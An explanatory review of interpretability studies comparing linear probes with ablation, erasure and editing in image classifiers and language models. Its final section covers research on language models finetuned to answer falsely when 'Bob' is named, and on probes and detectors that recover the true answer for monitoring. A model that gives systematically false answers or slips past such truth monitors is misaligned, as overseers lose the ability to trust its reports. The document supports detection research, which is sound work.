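Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they measured the selectivity and magnitude of each unit. Selectivity is the unit's average activation on pictures of that class minus its average on other pictures. Magnitude is its average activation on all pictures.

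Researchers divided each layer's units into four bands by selectivity, then each band into four by magnitude, which gave a 4 × 4 grid of equally sized groups. They fitted a linear probe to each group. They also set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

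The probes did best on the most selective units, including units that responded much less to the class than to other classes. Ablation did the most harm in a smaller set of units, those that were both most selective for the class and most active. Removing the units that responded mainly to other classes did not stop the network from identifying the class. Few groups other than the most selective and active one mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes probably work as a guide to important units only because the units that probes read well partly overlap with the units that the network uses.

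In AlexNet, probe accuracy tended to rise with depth, but the layer where ablation did the most harm depended on the class. Ablation harmed bookcase predictions most at the third convolutional layer, where removing the most selective and active group of units lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places. It harmed predictions of the junco, a small bird, most at the second-to-last layer, and the rank never fell by more than 60 places. But groups in larger layers contain more units, so the harm is hard to compare across layers.

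Part of the pattern may come from the ablation itself, because setting a unit to zero is a bigger change the more active the unit is. A unit that responds mainly to other classes may be nearly inactive on a picture of a bookcase, so ablating it there would have little effect. The network could still rely on the unit being inactive, if activity in it would have lowered the score for "bookcase". Testing this would require activating the unit.

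The design also can't test the localisation claim directly, because it compares groups of units rather than whole layers. A probe on one sixteenth of a layer may miss much of what a probe on the full layer could read, and Hayne and colleagues did not look for a layer whose probe matched the full network's accuracy. A fall in the correct class's rank also doesn't always lower accuracy. A fall from first place to second turns a correct answer into an error, but a fall from 300th to 600th leaves accuracy unchanged.

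### Information that the task does not need

Hayne and colleagues used probes to detect the classes that the networks predict. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe for another property can succeed even when that property was useless to the network in training. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help the network choose an answer. They trained a second network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

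In one of the architectures that Ravichander and colleagues used, a probe for tense was 82.8 per cent accurate on the first network and 82.9 per cent on the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and almost the same for both networks.

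They also built an artificial task, in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe still detected the c well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller hidden layers, although these networks did the task equally well. Networks with spare capacity may therefore retain irrelevant information.

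These networks were older designs than transformers, and the probes had a hidden layer. The bigger limitation is that the probed properties were not the labels the networks predicted. But if information that a network doesn't use correlates with the labels, a probe for the labels could still use it.

### Erasing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it. They used the repeated form of erasure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the final layer of BERT, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to output, and its accuracy without any erasure was 94 per cent.

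The erasure experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage came from losing directions alone. The second supplied the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage. This control is lenient, because adding the correct values to intact activations also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

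Probe accuracy did not predict which properties mattered for word prediction. Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy and the ends with 83 per cent, but erasing either property slightly improved word prediction. Probes were least accurate, at 76 per cent, on dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, yet erasing these labels reduced word prediction accuracy to 7 per cent. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero, though six properties are too few to measure it well.

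BERT made some use of phrase boundaries in a second experiment, where it predicted hidden words, as it does in most of its training. It was right 57.7 per cent of the time. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent.

The largest effects were partly an artefact of the method. To erase dependency labels, INLP removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Removing as many random directions was almost as harmful. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with INLP and two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activations of all other examples to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes all linearly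 readable information about the labels.

In the rerun of INLP, erasing random directions did more harm than erasing the directions INLP chose for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two properties. The table shows the percentage accuracy of word prediction in the original INLP experiment and with the two newer methods. The figures in brackets are for erasing the same number of random directions.

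| Property erased | INLP (original study) | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dependency label | 7.1 (12.3) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed part of speech | 12.3 (56.5) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad part of speech | 61.9 (89.7) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

The newer results give better evidence that BERT uses these properties, even though the effects are much smaller. Removing the 45 directions linked to detailed parts of speech lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, while removing 45 random directions hardly affects it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the experiments on named entities or phrase boundaries.

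A property can also matter for some predictions and hardly at all for others, a difference that average accuracy would hide. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about broad parts of speech in the hidden-word experiment, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

The most relevant results for the first matching layer come from Elazar and colleagues, who erased broad parts of speech at different layers. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but erasing them did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 41 points. When the words were hidden, probes read parts of speech accurately only in the last layers, but erasing them was most harmful around layer 3 and at layer 12. The first layer with an accurate probe would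 not have identified the layer where erasure mattered most in either case. These erasures used INLP, so the exact losses may be too large here as well.

### When removal leaves the output unchanged

If removing a feature doesn't change the output, the model may not use that feature, but there are other possible reasons. The simplest is redundancy. Suppose two units each signal that a picture contains a cat, and the network outputs "cat" if either is active. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise cats. A researcher who only ablated the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

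Later layers can also recover what an erasure removed. Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one layer of BERT and fitted new probes to the layers after it. When the input words were not masked, erasure in any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasure in the second part of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, and the later layers, which are nonlinear, may be able to convert the remaining traces of the property back into linear form. Erasing a feature at an early matching layer is therefore particularly likely to understate its importance.

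A third possibility is compensation, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes in a language model that recalls facts. After one attention layer was ablated, another contributed more to the answer than before. The late fully connected layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and they can also help to offset an ablation by lowering that score less. The study found compensation even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and might be expected to encourage compensation.

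Suppose one attention layer adds 4 to the score of the correct token, a second adds nothing, and a late layer subtracts 3, for a total of 1. If we ablate the first layer, the second adds 2 and the late layer subtracts only 1, so the total is still 1. The final score does not change, even though the ablated layer made the largest contribution to the original prediction.

Researchers can check for these effects by removing several likely copies together, refitting probes to the later layers to see whether the feature has come back, and measuring each layer's contribution to the output scores before and after the ablation. Without such checks, a null result is weak evidence that the model does not use a feature.

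### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where causal tracing suggests the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed the facts at many depths, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20.

For each fact, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one fully connected layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

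rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

They repeated the edit at nine layers. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at all the others except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

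When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used less reliable editing methods and other goals, such as making the model forget a fact or forcing the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Across all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since where a model carries a fact may differ from where to intervene to change it. So a successful edit at some layer is not good evidence that the model had completed the feature there, because the same edit might have worked ten layers earlier or later.

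### Probes that outperform the model's output

A probe can also be more accurate than the network it reads, in which case the features the probe uses can't fully explain the network's predictions. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) studies image classifiers trained on partly random labels. These networks learned to reproduce most or all of the wrong training labels, and so did worse on new pictures. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted probes to the hidden layers using the same corrupted labels and tested them on new pictures with correct labels. For most of the networks, at least one layer's probe was more accurate than the network.

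Ordinary linear probes, fitted by minimising cross-entropy, often lost accuracy as the network did. Ketha and Ramaswamy got better results from a linear probe that calculates one typical direction for each class and chooses the class whose direction best fits the new picture. They suspect that this helps because the probe is not fitted to reproduce every training label, some of which are wrong. A related nonlinear probe did better still on the early layers of ResNet-18.

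When enough of the labels were wrong, that nonlinear probe was more accurate at some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 than the network itself was at its best point in training. A search for the first matching layer with this probe would have stopped at a layer that passed without any training. The features that led the trained network to its wrong answers clearly lay elsewhere.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the weights of the network's head with the linear probe's class directions. In most cases, this raised accuracy on new pictures without further training, but it lowered accuracy for ResNet-18 with few wrong labels. The edited network makes the same predictions as the last-layer probe by construction, so this confirms the sufficiency claim for that layer. It doesn't show that the original head used those directions, and the rise in accuracy suggests that the head had not made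 full use of them.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar mismatch in language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one. In all five model set-ups, a linear probe could tell these contexts from correct ones with an AUC above 0.98. The same probe was no better than guessing at predicting which of the wrong contexts would lead the model to a wrong final answer, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53.

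The probe may only have learned that a wrong number was present, and a new probe fitted to the final outcome might predict it better. Another result makes it harder to explain the gap in this way. Switching on extended reasoning in Qwen3-4B left the probe's AUC almost unchanged, but accuracy on problems with a planted error fell from 27.9 to 1.2 per cent. The weights were the same in both cases, so something that the probe did not measure must have changed the answers. (Accuracy on problems without an error also fell, from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent.)

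When Goel and colleagues had the models recalculate the wrong step, the probe detected an error in 32 to 39 per cent of cases, down from at least 96 per cent. The final answers did not improve by a similar amount. This suggests that the signal was not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, they changed the text rather than the activations, and they leave a direct test to future work.

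### When the probe's direction does change the output

Some probe directions do affect the output, which is reasonable evidence for the localisation claim. Examples include the board edits in Othello-GPT and the tuned-lens directions that Belrose and colleagues erased. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues provide a more recent example. They compare the erased directions with random ones, which matters because a large enough push in almost any direction could change a prediction.

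These results show that a model can use what a probe reads, but localisation also requires all the features behind the prediction to be present at the probed layer. The Othello-GPT experiment edited activations from a chosen layer onwards, so it does not show that editing only the first of those layers would have been enough. Even if it had been, later layers might normally add other features that affect the prediction.

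A stricter test would run two experiments at the first matching layer. In the first, researchers would run the network on a picture of a cat, but replace the part of the activations that the probe reads with the same part from a picture of a dog. If the layer does localise the features and the probe has found the right ones, the network should now answer "dog". In the second, they would replace everything else in the layer instead, and the network should still answer "cat". The first experiment would fail if the probe had picked up a feature the network doesn't use, and the second could fail if the network relied on other information in the same layer. None of these studies ran both experiments at a first matching layer.

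## How the first matching layer does on shifted data and new tasks

A probe that matches the full model on familiar test data may stop working when the data change. Researchers can check this by scoring the unchanged probe on the new data, which tests whether what it relies on still indicates the label. They can also fit a new probe to the same layer with new examples, but this test is easier to pass because the new probe can use features that the old one ignored.

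### New classes

The transfer tests in *The Tunnel Effect* use refitted probes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained MLPs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, froze them, and then trained and scored linear probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In most cases, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel (the layers after the point where accuracy on the original classes levels off) and then fell.

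In VGG-19, the fall began around layer 7 regardless of how many CIFAR-100 classes the probes had to distinguish. When the networks were instead trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and the probes on CIFAR-10, the fall began at a later layer in networks trained on more classes.

Transfer accuracy closely followed the numerical rank of the activations, which drops in the tunnel. To see why a lower rank could reduce transfer accuracy, suppose layer k has two activations, (a, b), where a separates cats from lorries and b separates oaks from maples. The later layers output (3a, 0). A probe for cats and lorries does as well on this output as on layer k, but a probe for oaks and maples drops to chance.

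Results on STL-10 fit this explanation. Its pictures come from ImageNet, but nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, and accuracy on it fell less in the tunnel than on any other new dataset. The tunnel seems mainly to discard information that isn't needed to tell the original classes apart. Good transfer from layer 7 is therefore weak evidence about the network's CIFAR-10 predictions, because a network can have a feature like b without using it.

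Transfer accuracy didn't always fall steadily. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it jumped at layer 29, nine layers after the first to pass the 95 per cent threshold. Without skip connections, the jump disappeared and the overall loss of accuracy was worse.

Harun and colleagues measured how much transfer accuracy a network keeps up to its last layer before the head:

share retained = accuracy at that layer / accuracy at the best layer

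If the best layer scores 60 per cent on a new dataset and the last layer scores 48, the network retains 80 per cent of its best layer's score. The networks compared differed in one respect, and results were averaged over eight new datasets.

| What differed | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Training pictures left as they were | 64.3% |
| Training pictures randomly cropped and flipped | 78.4% |
| VGG variant with 11 layers | 89.2% |
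| VGG variant with 17 layers | 69.4% |
| VGG variants that shrink the picture in all five stages | 64.9% |
| VGG variants that shrink it only in the last three | 84.4% |

The 11-layer VGG variant that shrank the image only in the last three stages had no tunnel for any of the new datasets, so probing an earlier layer would not have improved accuracy. The same was true of most of the widely used ImageNet models that Harun and colleagues tested.

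The first matching layer can therefore be too early or too late for transfer. It may come too early in a network without a tunnel. In the 17-layer variant that Harun and colleagues trained on small ImageNet-100 images, it came five layers too late.

### Learning a second task

Networks tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. In *The Tunnel Effect*, VGG-19 forgot its first task after learning a second. Masarczyk and colleagues then put back the tunnel saved after the first task, but a new head still recovered more of the network's performance on that task from the extractor than from the tunnel's output.

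Harun and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100, and got the opposite result.

| Network and data | From the extractor | Through the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 32 × 32 pixels | 45.6% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 224 × 224 pixels | 52.5% | 57.2% |

Swapping tunnels between checkpoints also lowered accuracy sharply here, though it had hardly mattered in VGG-19. With the second task's tunnel, first-task accuracy fell from 64.0 to 37.6 per cent with small images and from 74.4 to 54.3 per cent with large ones.

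A mismatch between the parts could explain the damage from swapping, but it is harder to see how it would explain the advantage of reading after the tunnel. If the tunnel only rearranged the extractor's features linearly, a new linear head should do about as well before the tunnel as after it. The last three or four layers of ResNet-18 therefore probably computed something useful, even though they came after the layer that passed the 95 per cent threshold. The larger number of classes may be the reason, but the two studies also used different architectures.

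### The same classes in shifted pictures

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) kept the labels the same and changed the images. They fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of frozen networks and compared them with refitting only the head, a common remedy for shifted data. The classifiers learn from examples of the shifted data in the few-shot design, and only from the network's original training data in the zero-shot design.

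One test used coloured MNIST, in which the network must decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In the training data, the digit's colour predicts the label better than the digit does, because some labels are wrong. In the shifted data, colour is unrelated to the label. The best intermediate layer beat a refitted head by 12 percentage points in the few-shot design and 7 in the zero-shot design.

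The gains were larger for groups rare in the training data. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, and most training pictures pair each kind of bird with its usual background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, few of them blond men. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group it did worst on. For the last two rows, Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers to a separate set of pictures with equal numbers from every group.

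| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| New head on the last layer, original training data | 79.4% | 56.0% |
| Best earlier layer, original training data | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| New head on the last layer, balanced data | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Best earlier layer, balanced data | 93.0% | 89.7% |

With balanced data, the last layer does almost as well as the best earlier one, so it must still contain most of the information needed to classify the rare groups. The 26-point difference on CelebA arises when the classifier learns only from the original training data. It therefore has more to do with which feature the classifier picks up than with which features the layer contains.

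Like Ketha and Ramaswamy's result, this one counts against localisation. On the worst CelebA group, a linear readout of an earlier layer is right far more often than the full network, so the features it uses cannot explain the network's many mistakes on that group.

Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too closely adapted to the training data, possibly because the network has memorised its few examples of rare groups. To test whether this layer responds more strongly to the shift, they compared distances between activations within each group:

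sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

D is the average squared distance between pictures from the two sets. If D is 10 among training pictures of blond men and 12 between those pictures and the test pictures, the sensitivity is 0.2. For rare groups, sensitivity was usually much higher at the last layer than at earlier ones, as expected if the network had memorised the training examples.

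These results don't show that the first matching layer is the right one to use. Uselis and Oh chose each layer by its accuracy on shifted examples, even in the zero-shot design. The fifth of eight layers already reached 80.6 per cent on CelebA, and the seventh reached 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds. On coloured MNIST, the last layer was the most accurate on data like the training data, so choosing by that accuracy would have missed the layer that handled the shift best.

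The advantage was also much smaller in other tests. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy noise, blur and similar damage, the zero-shot gain was 2 to 5 points. On four altered versions of ImageNet it was 0.3 to 2 points, and Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test pictures. That favours the earlier layers, because the best of several scores tends to beat a single score partly by luck. Vision transformers gained less than ResNets. With plenty of shifted examples, a ResNet gained 16.8 points on coloured MNIST, while a vision transformer gained 1.1. On damaged CIFAR-100 pictures, the transformer's last layer beat the best earlier layer by 0.2 points.

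### Middle layers of language models

The last layer is often not the best one to read in language models either. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a layer's activations as a numerical summary of a text, for example to find similar texts. Intermediate layers consistently provided stronger features than the last one, both in transformers and in state-space models (another kind of network for processing sequences).

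This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that probe accuracy fell in later layers on some yes-or-no tasks. A middle layer can give the best embedding even if the model needs every later layer to produce its answer.

### Models that answer falsely for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) tested whether probes still find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

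In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 23 + 45, he rejects 68 and accepts 78. In another set, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not".

Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer and scored them by AUROC, which Guo and colleagues called AUC. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random example whose correct label is "true" above a random one whose correct label is "false", so guessing gives 0.5.

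To choose a layer, they used a rule that they call the Earliest Informative Layer. It selects the smallest k for which:

AUROC_k − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

AUROC_k is the score of the probe at layer k, and AUROC_max is the best score at any layer, both on held-out examples of the kind used for fitting. (If every probe does worse than guessing, no layer qualifies and the rule selects the middle one.)

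This rule requires a probe to achieve 95 per cent of the best probe's gain over chance, whereas the stricter rule described earlier uses the full model's gain. It can therefore select a layer even if no probe matches the model.

In the hardest test, the probes trained on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and were tested on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer nearly always agree, so a probe could learn to predict either, just as the probe in the cow and camel example could have used the ground or the animal. With Bob, the two answers can differ, so the test can show which one the probe learned.

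Mallen and colleagues report the result as a share of a performance gap:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A final-layer probe trained on Bob's own answers sets the floor at 0.53, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt sets the ceiling at 0.87. The best of the seven methods fills in each possible answer in turn and fits one probe to both sets of activations. It scored 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling, and recovered 89 per cent with questions of every difficulty. An ordinary probe on the last token of the question recovered 68 and 81 per cent respectively.

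These probes read the Earliest Informative Layer, which is usually well before the final layer. Probes at later layers transferred less predictably and sometimes matched Bob's false answers. But the correct answer could still be read from the final layer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe there using correct answers to Bob's questions, it scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

A final-layer probe can therefore learn to detect the truth if its training examples include cases where the model is wrong and someone knows the right answer, but in practice those labels may not exist. A probe trained only on Alice's questions can instead learn to detect the answer the model is about to give, which predicts her labels equally well. At a middle layer, the model may not have formed that answer yet, so a probe is less likely to pick it up in place of the truth. In the CelebA results,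 too, the last layer contained the useful information, but a probe fitted to the original data often missed it.

This is good evidence that an early layer chosen by a matching rule can be a useful place to read what a model knows. A monitor that checks the truth of a model's answers could use such a layer. But a high score on familiar questions did not reliably predict whether one of these probes would transfer, and the layer still had to be chosen with care.

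The experiment does not show that the output depends on what the probe reads. When Bob is in the prompt, the probe usually indicates the right answer and the model gives the wrong one. The model might still use the right answer to produce the wrong one. To answer an addition question as Bob, it could work out the true sum and then raise the first digit. But for the sentence pairs it only has to look for a negation word, so it could respond without using the right answer.

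Mallen and colleagues ran a limited causal test by flipping the activations along the probe's direction. In the middle layers, where the probes transferred best, this had relatively little effect on the model's answers. They warn that the later layers may handle altered activations badly, so the weak effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the information the probe detects.

They also built a detector that combines the probe scores from all layers. It learns the usual pattern of scores on Alice's easy questions and measures how far each new example is from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without training on any false answers. Scores from the whole network can therefore help detect untrustworthy answers that a single early layer may miss if it represents the truth in much the same way for Alice and Bob.

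Mallen and colleagues caution that their finding may not hold for language models in general. Finetuning taught each model only two ways of answering one kind of question, and a model is unlikely to keep a separate, always readable record of what every possible character believes.
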